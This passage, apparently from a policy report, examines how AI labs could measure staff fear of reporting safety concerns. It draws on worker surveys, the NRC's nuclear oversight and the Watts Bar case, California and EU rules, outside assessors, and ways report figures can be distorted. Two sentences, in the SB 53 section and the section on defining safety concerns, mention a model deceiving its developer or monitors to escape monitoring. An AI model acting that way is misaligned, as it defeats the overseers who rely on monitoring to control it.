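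Fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers gives that precision but protects staff somewhat less. The garment study tried to fix it at two in every ten within each team. If a team of ten has exactly two automatic "yes" answers and the records show three, at least one person must really have said "yes". A small lab should instead fix the number across its whole workforce and accept that it can't say much about single teams.

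A direct question gives the smallest margin of error, but the estimate may be too low because some staff won't admit they kept quiet. Suppose 20% of staff have kept quiet out of fear and half of them deny it. With 200 respondents, the direct survey would show about 10%, give or take 4 points, and the lab would wrongly rule out the true figure of 20%.

Garbling also makes follow-up questions impossible, because a survey can't ask people why they kept quiet if they never said they had. The garment researchers could therefore ask only the direct group whether they had used an internal channel. A lab should probably garble only the one or two most sensitive questions, such as whether the respondent has kept quiet out of fear, and ask everyone directly what they expect would happen if they reported. It could learn more about why people keep quiet from confidential interviews, which nuclear regulators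 also use.

None of this corrects for people who don't answer. If half the staff respond and 20% of them have kept quiet, but 40% of the other half have too, the survey result is 20% when the true figure is 30%. In the garment study, most people who didn't take part couldn't be reached by phone. Lab staff who don't answer would more likely be choosing not to, possibly out of fear.

### The Movchan Agency survey

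*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on Movchan Agency's October 2026 survey of "AI workers". In the survey, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

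The headline refers to "safety concerns", but the question also covered other concerns. A salesperson who let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass would count, and so would an engineer who kept quiet about doubts that a feature would be ready on time. Someone who stayed silent in a meeting may also have raised the matter with their manager afterwards, which would be an internal report.

As Mousicos describes it, the question also had no time limit, so it could count people who kept quiet only once, years ago. Suppose a random 20% of workers keep quiet in any six months. After four years, 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, will have done so at least once. The same people probably keep quiet repeatedly, so the real total would grow more slowly. Still, a figure of 82% over a career is compatible with people speaking up most of the time.

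Recruitment could also explain the number. If 60% of all AI workers had kept quiet at some point, and those people were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, 82% of respondents would say they had. In another result, 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability, a possible sign that the survey attracted people who were already worried.

"AI worker" could mean a researcher who trains models at OpenAI, a programmer at a firm that builds on those models, or an office worker who uses a chatbot. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey of people who use AI in their jobs, by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. This 30% should not be compared with the 82%, because both the questions and the workers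 differ.

The published percentages don't show whether the respondents were a fair sample of lab staff, so readers can't treat 82% as a rate for AI labs. The percentages do suggest that some people in the industry have kept quiet for fear of losing their reputation or their shares, which fits the risks that lab staff face. Because the survey ran only once, it can't show whether silence is becoming more common.

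### The AIWI–Coventry survey

AIWI developed its survey with Coventry University in Britain and aimed it much more directly at the labs, inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, what concerns staff are aware of, how companies evaluate those concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. Coventry's ethics board approved the structure and the questions.

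The AIWI survey has several of the protections described above. It runs on LimeSurvey, an outside platform, and AIWI urges people to use a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. If respondents leave contact details, AIWI stores them separately from their answers.

It is harder to verify that anonymous respondents work at a lab. AIWI has four checks for this. It recruits through particular entry points, which give a first indication of who is responding. It watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and it asks for trivial details that only an insider would know. After the survey closes, it plans to remove self-contradictory responses.

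These checks should keep out casual intruders and automated responses, but they would be less effective against a recent ex-employee, who would know the same trivia. AIWI says it uses no cookies and doesn't track IP addresses, so it may struggle to notice if one person answers twice.

The privacy promises also seem inconsistent. The page advertises "no metadata collection", but AIWI says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Both could be true if the first refers to network data, such as IP addresses, and the second to timing and clicks. A worried employee might not assume that, and AIWI could easily clarify the wording.

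AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results should be more useful for learning what stops people from reporting than for estimating how many stay silent, because the people who take part, as with AIWI's interviews, may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, which removes one motive for staff to make their own employer look good. It also means a board that wants to know about its own lab would have to run its own survey.

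## How nuclear regulators detect fear of reporting

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear plants and keeps inspectors at them. It also checks whether staff are afraid to report safety concerns, and it can act before anyone has proved retaliation. Since the 1990s, it has treated fear of reporting as a safety problem in itself.

### What the NRC looks for

The NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) told plant owners that the agency expected them to maintain a *safety conscious work environment*, where employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) adds that the employer should review concerns promptly, resolve them properly and tell the person who raised them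 what happened. A plant would therefore also fall short if employees could report without fear but reporting was futile because nothing got fixed.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 uses "chilling effect" for a perception that the employer is discouraging safety concerns, when that perception is set off by an event, conversation, decision or policy change. If the perception is not isolated, for example because a whole shift crew shares it, the NRC calls this a *chilled work environment*. This is broader than the definition of a chilling effect used here for AI labs, which requires a fall in reporting. Under the NRC's definition, a department can be chilled even if its frightened staff still report everything.

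The NRC expects companies to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but none of its regulations requires one. Retaliation is illegal, and the NRC can penalise both the company and the managers responsible. When a worker reports retaliation, the NRC first screens the complaint using much the same four questions as any other investigator of retaliation. The last question is whether the worker was harmed partly because they raised a concern. Only 41% of the retaliation complaints about reactors in 2024 contained enough facts to pass this screening. The NRC can find a chilled work environment without answering any of the four questions, because people may also keep quiet when they wrongly believe that a colleague was punished.

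### From an allegation to a letter

The process often starts with an *allegation*, an unproven claim to the NRC that something is wrong with an activity it regulates. The NRC received 261 in 2024. *Management of Allegations* (NRC, 2024) requires staff to protect the identity of people who make allegations, with exceptions for court orders, urgent safety issues and investigations of retaliation. The inspectors based at a plant are told which allegations about it are open. To look for fear of reporting, analysts focus on allegations from current and former workers and on anonymous allegations, which they assume come from people who work at the plant.

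The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests comparing the number of allegations the NRC receives with the number of concerns that staff raise internally. A plant normally has a corrective action programme, which tracks problems until someone fixes them, and often an employee concerns programme for people who don't want to go through their managers. In an invented example, staff raise 400 concerns internally and 4 with the NRC one year, then 300 internally and 12 with the NRC the next. The NRC's share has risen from 1% to 3.8%, which suggests that some people are bypassing their employer. If the figures had instead fallen to 200 and 2, the share would still be 1%, and the more likely explanation would be that the plant had fewer problems.

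The comparison misses anyone who is afraid to tell either the employer or the NRC. People may also go to the NRC because they think their managers will do nothing, not because they fear them. The NRC warns that no single indicator is enough and that there is no absolute measure of an unhealthy environment. Routine inspections partly make up for what the comparison misses. Every two years, inspectors review how a plant finds and fixes problems, and NRC instructions tell them to also confirm that it has a safety conscious work environment. These inspections happen whether or not anyone has complained, so they don't reveal that somebody did.

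A sudden rise in allegations can prompt a closer look. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, according to NRC figures. The agency reviewed the plant and substantiated allegations of a chilled work environment in its operations department. It did not need to prove retaliation first. By the end of April 2025, it had not substantiated any retaliation complaint made in 2024 at any plant, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Allegations about Saint Lucie fell to 3 in 2025, which could mean that the plant had improved or that people had given up on reporting.

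Inspectors then talk to staff in focus groups and one-to-one interviews. They ask whether people are willing to raise concerns, whether the two internal systems work, and whether management prevents retaliation. The NRC requires inspectors to train in moderating focus groups before they run one.

If the evidence is strong enough, the NRC can send the company a *chilling effect letter*. The decision depends on how widely employees share the fear of reporting, and no set number of frightened employees triggers a letter. The fear often comes from something less than retaliation. In the 56 chilling effect concerns that the NRC received about reactors in 2023, the most commonly alleged cause was managers' behaviour, such as asking employees why they had written up a problem or telling them to discuss it with management first.

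This system may change. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, a presidential order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its rules and guidance.

### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. In December 2015, someone there told the NRC about problems with how the plant handled safety concerns. A few weeks later, TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, received a complaint about a chilled and hostile environment in the operations department, whose staff run the reactors.

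The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) includes a review by NTD, a consulting firm, which traced the problem back to at least 2009. That year the NRC issued a *confirmatory order*, a binding set of commitments, after investigations at another TVA plant, Browns Ferry. In one case, a mechanic had lost his position for raising a safety concern. A 2013 survey ranked Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety conscious work environment. In 2015 TVA switched to a survey firm that had no nuclear data for comparison, then cited the new results as an improvement.

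NTD also drew on more than 400 interviews by the inspector general's staff. One person said that at a meeting of about 100 people before the 2015 refuelling outage, a planned shutdown, a senior manager asked whether anyone doubted they could finish in 30 days and said anyone who did should leave. Two people remembered a manager saying operators would no longer have a "pocket veto" over scheduled work.

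The NRC sent its letter on 23 March 2016. *TVA/Wetzel* (Kabat, 2019), a lawyer's file of exhibits for a later complaint, reproduces the letter and the inspection report that followed. The NRC concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns because they feared retaliation and thought nobody was addressing them. It was also worried that people outside the control room were putting undue pressure on the operators inside. It stated that it had found no serious safety violations.

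The NRC asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter promptly, and to send a plan within 30 days that would cover six points:

- what TVA would do immediately to keep performance acceptable;
- how people independent of the operations department would assess the problem;
- how well TVA had carried out the 2009 order;
- whether other departments had the same problem;
- what TVA would fix, and how it would measure the results;
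- how it would deal with the past performance of its two internal reporting systems.

TVA replied on 22 April with 51 actions, 25 of them already complete. NTD doubted that the actions would have a lasting effect, because TVA had blamed poor communication and mistaken perceptions instead of the conduct of senior managers.

In September the NRC sent a team to check. The team randomly selected 10 to 20% of the staff in each of eight departments and put them in focus groups with people from the same department and level, so that nobody had to speak in front of a boss. It heard from 136 people in total, including those it interviewed separately. Operators reported slight improvements, but the team found similar problems in other departments. Nearly everyone said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, yet nearly half thought doing so could lead to retaliation. Many said they would not raise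 concerns unrelated to nuclear safety, but the examples they gave, such as faulty procedures and jobs signed off before they were finished, could well have affected it.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure, because people in a focus group influence one another, but it is much more informative than the plant's own monitoring. A panel at Watts Bar had rated the environment for raising concerns a "strength" in November 2015, while the operations department was becoming chilled. The panel rated it "acceptable" just before the letter and again two months after it. These ratings relied partly on short surveys showing that most staff were willing to raise concerns. The surveys had no questions about whether people expected retaliation or thought that anyone would fix the problem. Many staff also doubted that their answers were anonymous, because they confused these surveys with others that included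 questions about age range, gender and work unit.

The NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other US plant. Eighteen came in the first eight months and 16 in the last four, so the monthly rate rose from 2.25 to 4 even though TVA had by then taken many of its promised actions. The inspector general found this worrying. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 7% of the time. The letter may also have reminded staff that they could go to the NRC. Sequoyah, another TVA plant, came second with 18 allegations, yet operations staff there told interviewers that they generally felt free to raise concerns. A high count was therefore a good reason to investigate, but it couldn't establish that staff were afraid to report.

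In March 2017 the NRC reported that TVA had failed to carry out requirements of the 2009 order and had given the NRC inaccurate information in a letter about the chilled work environment. According to the inspector general, TVA's April 2016 reply had indicated that its evaluation of the order was complete when it was not. Giving the NRC inaccurate information breaks a regulation, though having a chilled work environment does not. TVA objected that much of NTD's evidence was out of date and questioned NTD's methods. It also said it had already acknowledged the chilled environment and management's part in creating it.

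After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a new confirmatory order, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Holding Public Meeting on Status of TVA's Work Environment* (2018) reports that TVA agreed to many corrective actions covering its nuclear plants and corporate offices. The NRC was still holding public meetings on TVA's progress in October 2018, two and a half years after the letter. From 2022 to 2025, the NRC received 6, 11, 5 and 3 allegations per year, respectively, from workers and anonymous sources at Watts Bar. These counts can't be compared directly with the 34 in 2016, which may include other sources.

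### Which steps would work at an AI lab

Some of the NRC's steps depend on its legal powers or the nuclear industry's detailed records, but others need little more than access to staff.

| Step | What it depends on | Would it work at an AI lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Count allegations made to an outside body | One regulator that counts them the same way everywhere | Poorly, because staff take concerns to several outside bodies |
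| Compare them with internal reports | A fairly complete internal log | Only if the lab logs concerns raised in meetings and with managers |
| Interview a random sample of staff | Access and trained interviewers | Yes, with extra care in small teams |
| Decide whether staff are afraid | Honest answers about what they expect | Yes |
| Demand a plan and check it | A licence, and penalties for false statements | Only if a law, contract or the board gives someone that power |

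The biggest difference between nuclear and AI oversight is that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, while AI labs in the US don't need one to train or release a model. A chilling effect letter is formally a request, but the NRC, which sends it, also decides whether the plant may operate. The assessors now embedded at some labs have access to staff, as the NRC's resident inspectors do, but they can't order a lab to do anything. A lab's board could take on part of the regulator's role by requiring management to answer an assessor's findings within 30 days. Even with its much stronger powers, the NRC took more than a year after its letter to Watts Bar to issue a new order.

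Safety concerns are also harder to define at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant. The NRC's policy covers matters within its jurisdiction, and inspectors can check a complaint about a valve against a written procedure. A researcher who warns that the next model may learn to deceive its monitors is making a forecast that may be impossible to confirm until the model exists. The nuclear industry has a useful category for some of these cases, the *differing professional opinion*, which covers a sincere disagreement with a management decision or established practice on technical, legal or policy grounds. An AI lab could log forecasts this way without ruling on whether they were correct.

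An assessor can investigate fear without settling that question either, because a researcher may expect to lose projects for warning about a model whether or not the warning is right. This is why the interviews and the finding based on perception apply best to AI labs. Assessors would need to ask careful questions even if safety had a settled definition, since the staff at Watts Bar had one and still interpreted it too narrowly. An assessor at a lab should ask about specific kinds of concern, including doubts about a launch date or a test method, because staff may not think of these as "safety".

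In small teams the assessor should invite everyone, because a random sample might be a single person. Comparisons between companies would be weaker than in the nuclear industry, because only a handful of labs train the most advanced models. TVA could learn that Watts Bar was in the bottom tenth of the industry because there were dozens of plants to compare. At an AI lab, an assessor would learn more by comparing departments within the lab than by comparing it with other labs.

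A company can follow one part of the NRC's guidance without an outside body. Before it dismisses or demotes someone who has raised a concern, the NRC suggests that senior managers check whether the decision matches how the company has treated similar cases, and whether the supervisor seems to be rushing unnecessarily. If the decision is justified but could look like retaliation, the NRC suggests they consider delaying it, explaining the reasons to the person affected and, as far as privacy allows, telling other staff about it. The company can also keep paying someone who alleges retaliation until it has reviewed the case. A lab that did this before dismissals like OpenAI's in October 2026 still couldn't tell its staff everything, but it could tell them that someone outside the employee's management chain had reviewed the decision, and what that person had checked.

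## Who should see the figures, and how they can be distorted

A lab that measures how willing its staff are to report safety concerns has to decide who sees the results. The managers who could do the most about a bad result often have the most reason to hide it. Neither California nor the EU requires AI labs to publish how many safety concerns their staff raise, but both have rules or guidance relevant to who inside a lab should know.

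### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state law that protects some AI staff from retaliation, also requires the largest developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who uses the channel a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

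The company only has to open this channel to *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Most such incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, but a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is presumably covered. It is less clear whether an engineer who trains them is, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope ambiguous. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

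The channel is for concerns about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophe, or about a breach of the act itself. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, a large developer breaches it by skipping a test it committed to in its framework. LawAI notes that all employees with California contracts, not just covered employees, are protected when they report a breach.

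A board that received only what the act requires would learn little about fear. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, of whom 150 are covered (these figures and those in the worked examples below are invented). The quarterly bundle need not include anything from the other 1,850, or anything the 150 told their managers instead of reporting through the channel. Executives may also read reports about their own launches, because the act withholds a report from an officer only if it accuses that officer of wrongdoing. A researcher who writes that a test was too short may not be accusing anyone.

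From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. The summary will cover only reports that the attorney general's office has reviewed, and it will combine them and leave out names. Concerns that stayed inside a company won't appear. If the total is low, the public won't be able to check why, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

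Congress could override some of this. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, with federal rules. The proposal had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and it is unclear whether it would affect the channel for covered employees.

### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

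The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure lists seven examples of what that looks like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from advanced models;
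- people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework;
- staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find;
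- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

In both sets of rules, the examples about surveys and channels come closest to requiring labs to measure fear. But they are only examples, and neither sets a threshold. A lab could satisfy the survey example by asking everyone whether they would feel comfortable reporting, though most answers would be guesses from people who have never seen a problem. It could satisfy the channel example with a hotline that gets many reports, even if most of them are complaints about pay.

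The example about retaliation mentions only information given to the authorities, although people usually raise concerns with their employer first. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had gone to their employer first.

The EU's AI Office enforces the act for these models, and companies that sign the code must be able to show the office that they are following it. The office could therefore probably ask for survey results, but the companies don't have to publish them.

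### Protection for people who go to the authorities

The AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports back on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

At first, people who used the channel had no automatic protection against retaliation. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the European Commission said that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the act began that day, so the protection should now apply. AIWI warns that this protection depends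 on having a contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office would probably have to rely on its promise of confidentiality.

The US still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to widen the bill before passing it (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First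 Try*, 2026).

Any of these laws could change a lab's figures. Staff who feel better protected may report more internally or go to a regulator instead. A board should mark on its charts the date each protection takes effect, as it would for a change of definition.

### What companies publish, and how outsiders rate it

AIWI sorts AI companies into levels by how much they reveal about their whistleblowing systems. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, who investigates, how long each stage takes, and whether workers can enforce the rights it describes.

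Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice. As well as counts of reports and retaliation complaints, AIWI asks for:

- what the company fixed as a result of reports;
- how satisfied the people who reported were, and how often they appealed;
- what surveys show about whether staff know, understand and trust the system;
- regular reviews, ideally by an outside auditor, and the changes that followed.

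AIWI has rated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Only OpenAI is at Level 1, and none is at Level 2. Anthropic's rating may be out of date, because the company published a policy in December 2025, but that policy covers only breaches of the RSP, so AIWI could reasonably still withhold Level 1. No major lab had published outcomes by late 2026, so the Level 2 finding still held. The ratings measure only openness, and AIWI says a company could score well by publishing figures that show it retaliated.

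The Future of Life Institute's index covers company safety more broadly. For its late-2025 edition, the institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered, while the Chinese company Z.ai declined. The questions were about what policies promise. OpenAI and xAI, for example, said their policies set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving reports, and Google DeepMind said it aimed for a final outcome within 90 days. The institute did not ask how many reports a company had received or whether it had kept its promises.

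The index also includes a track record for each company, which the Future of Life Institute compiled from publicly reported incidents. It lists no incidents for DeepSeek or Z.ai, but that may only mean that few reporters are looking for them.

A public record also lags behind events, because a dispute can go on for weeks inside a company before outsiders have anything to list. The late-2025 edition listed no new incidents at OpenAI since the summer. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

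### Whether the new assessors can look at reporting

Outside assessors could fill part of this gap. In late September 2026, OpenAI signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Anthropic signed it too.

METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of examining how staff raise concerns. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. How the company handles staff concerns is arguably a safety practice, so METR could probably assess it, though news reports of the agreement don't mention the subject.

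Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, some details of model architecture, or legally privileged material. Lawyers often run investigations into retaliation, which can make the files privileged, so METR might not get to read the cases most relevant to fear. It could still ask staff what they expect to happen if they report a safety concern.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

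OpenAI's assessors work within agreed scopes, and in many cases the company can choose which staff they speak to. An assessor can't use interviews with staff the company picked to estimate how many people are afraid, even if the company didn't intend to bias the result. The most helpful change would be to let the assessor invite a random sample of staff.

Staff also need to know that they can safely talk to an assessor. Tomek Korbak says that when OpenAI fired him, it objected to how he had communicated with METR. Even if OpenAI was right, some of his former colleagues may now tell an assessor as little as possible. A written list of what staff may discuss would help them and give the company a clearer case if someone broke the rules.

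### How the figures go wrong

No major lab publishes reporting figures, so there is no public record of a lab distorting them, though it is fairly easy to see how one could.

Suppose a department head gets a bonus if the department logs fewer than five safety reports a year, and staff raise 12 concerns. He could fix the causes, frighten staff out of reporting, or ask his managers to settle eight of the concerns in conversation and log only four. All three could produce the same figure, but leaving the eight out of the log takes the least effort. The lab should therefore keep report counts out of bonuses and performance reviews.

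A target for more reports can also distort the figures, by making teams file reports when nobody is worried. If each of 100 teams has to file one report a quarter, the log gains 400 reports a year. At four hours each, handling them would take 1,600 hours, most of one person's working year, and an urgent report could sit unread among them. Counting severe reports separately helps, as long as the people who rate severity have no quota to meet.

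Targets for reply speed can produce empty replies. For a year, a company could write only "we are still investigating" in each monthly update that California requires. Asking the people who reported whether the reply dealt with what they had said is more useful than measuring speed.

A lab can also shrink its count by labeling concerns as something else, such as "technical disagreement", "personnel matter" or "already under discussion". Sometimes the label will be accurate. An outside reader can check by reviewing a random sample of what the lab left out. Suppose the lab logged 40 reports in a year and excluded 300 other remarks, and the reader decides that 6 of 60 sampled remarks should have been counted. That 10% rate suggests about 30 missing reports, although with a sample of this size the number could be anywhere from about 10, which is still a quarter of the logged total, to about 60.

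A manager who learns that her team has the highest level of fear in the lab might change how she runs meetings. She might also try to work out who complained, or remind everyone before the next survey that a bad score reflects on the whole team. The lab can avoid this by giving team results only to someone outside the manager's chain of command, who can then decide what to raise with her. But fair managers would then find out more slowly that their staff are afraid.

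Collecting these figures can itself frighten people. AIWI reports that, according to at least one former insider, managers were automatically notified when someone took whistleblowing training. Employees could see this as a warning to their boss, even if the lab only wanted to show that its training was reaching people. A record of who opened the reporting policy could cause the same fear. For both, the lab only needs totals for large departments, and it should tell staff exactly what it collects.

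### Confidentiality and small numbers

Labs have reasonable objections to sharing these figures widely. A report may describe an unreleased model or a security hole that an attacker could use. If only two people reported something in a quarter, colleagues may guess who they were. And a lab that discloses it received 48 reports could look more dangerous in a headline than a rival that publishes no figures.

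These objections apply much more strongly to the text of a report than to a count. A lab reveals nothing about its models by saying that staff made 48 safety reports and that it changed its decision in 11 cases. California's planned summary is already based on the assumption that combined figures can leave out trade secrets. A high count is harder to misread if the lab also publishes the share of staff with a concern who raised it.

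Combining figures protects people better, but it hides differences. A lab could replace every count under five with "fewer than five", but it would have to do this for at least two categories at once so that nobody could find the missing number by subtraction. Labs could also pool their figures through an outside body. But if five of six equally sized labs had 3 reports per 100 staff and the sixth had 0.5, the pooled rate would be about 2.6, and readers couldn't tell that staff at one lab were reporting almost nothing.

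Delaying publication helps when a figure would reveal an unannounced project or an open investigation. If the lab waits a year, it can finish the investigation and release the model first. But the model will then have been on sale for months before the public learns that staff stayed silent about it. The board and any outside assessor should get the figures without delay.

An outside audit lets someone check the originals without publishing them. The auditor could compare the log with launch files, reclassify a sample of excluded remarks and publish a short opinion on whether the figures are accurate. This costs money, staff must trust another reader, and the public cannot check the opinion for itself. An auditor who depends on the lab's fees also has a reason to be lenient.

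Anthropic's terms with METR would be a good starting point for such an audit. According to Infobae, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that evaluators must have no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially.

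With these protections, a lab could divide the information like this:

| Reader | What they get | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Board's safety committee | The full report every quarter, and the wording of severe reports | Management chooses what to include |
| Senior executives | The same figures, without small groups | They work out who criticised them |
| Managers | Department results once a year | They put pressure on their teams |
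| All staff | Company-wide figures, and examples of what changed | An example identifies a colleague |
| Outside assessor | The log, the survey method and a sample of original reports | Staff don't trust the assessor |
| Public | Yearly totals, after a delay | Readers take a high count as a bad sign |

The person who compiles the quarterly report should not run research or product development. The EU code has a similar rule for the executive who monitors systemic risk at larger companies.

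### A quarterly report for a lab of 2,000

A lab of this size could fit the report on one page, with six measures. A single quarter contains so few reports that each figure should cover the past four quarters and appear beside the figure for the previous four. In this example, the number of staff stays at 2,000.

| Measure | Source | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports per 100 staff | Log, all routes | 3.6 | 2.4 |
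| Share of staff with a concern who raised it | Confidential survey | 45% | 31% |
| Average chance staff give of being worse off after reporting | Confidential survey | 18% | 29% |
| Problems found in sampled launches that staff had already reported | Outside review | 10 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Reports that got a proper reply within 14 days | Case records | 84% | 85% |
| Reporters who left during the year, against matched colleagues | Staff records | 13% against 11% | 14% against 11% |

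An outside host invites a different 500 people to take the survey each quarter, so that everybody is invited once a year. If 60% answer and 15% of those have recently seen something concerning, each quarter adds 45 people who could have reported it. The share who did would have a margin of error of about 14 points for a single quarter and 7 for a full year. A lab that can't afford the launch review, the most expensive measure, could use exit interviews instead, though people who leave are less typical of staff.

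The example shows what growing fear might look like. Reports fell from 72 to 48, a change that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The share of people who raised their concern fell from 81 of 180 to 56 of 180, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. As many people saw a problem as before, so the lab probably didn't just become safer. Replies were as quick as before, which is weak evidence against futility as the cause, and staff thought punishment was more likely. The drop in the launch review could easily be due to chance.

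Reporters left only slightly more often than their colleagues in both years. This does not suggest that retaliation is growing, but fear can grow even if retaliation does not, so the board should also check whether fear has grown.

The board should open an inquiry when measures from two different sources worsen by more than chance would usually explain. The two survey measures count as one source because a change in who answers could shift both. If five unrelated sources each have a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one raises a false alarm at a given check, but only about a 2% chance that two or more do. However, the rule would miss real fear nearly half the time if that fear affected only the log, the survey and the launch review, and each had an even chance of showing it.

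For that reason, some events should lead to an inquiry whatever the figures show:

- a department releases a major model and logs no safety reports that year;
- the lab dismisses or demotes someone who recently raised a concern;
- an incident happens that several people saw coming and nobody reported.

Someone outside the management chain who answers to the board should lead the inquiry. They should first check for ordinary explanations, such as a new definition, a change in who answers the survey or a year with few launches. If those don't explain the pattern, they should interview a random sample of staff in confidence, as the NRC did at Watts Bar. The board should then tell staff what the inquiry found, even if it found nothing wrong, because people who are interviewed and hear nothing back may decide that speaking up was pointless.
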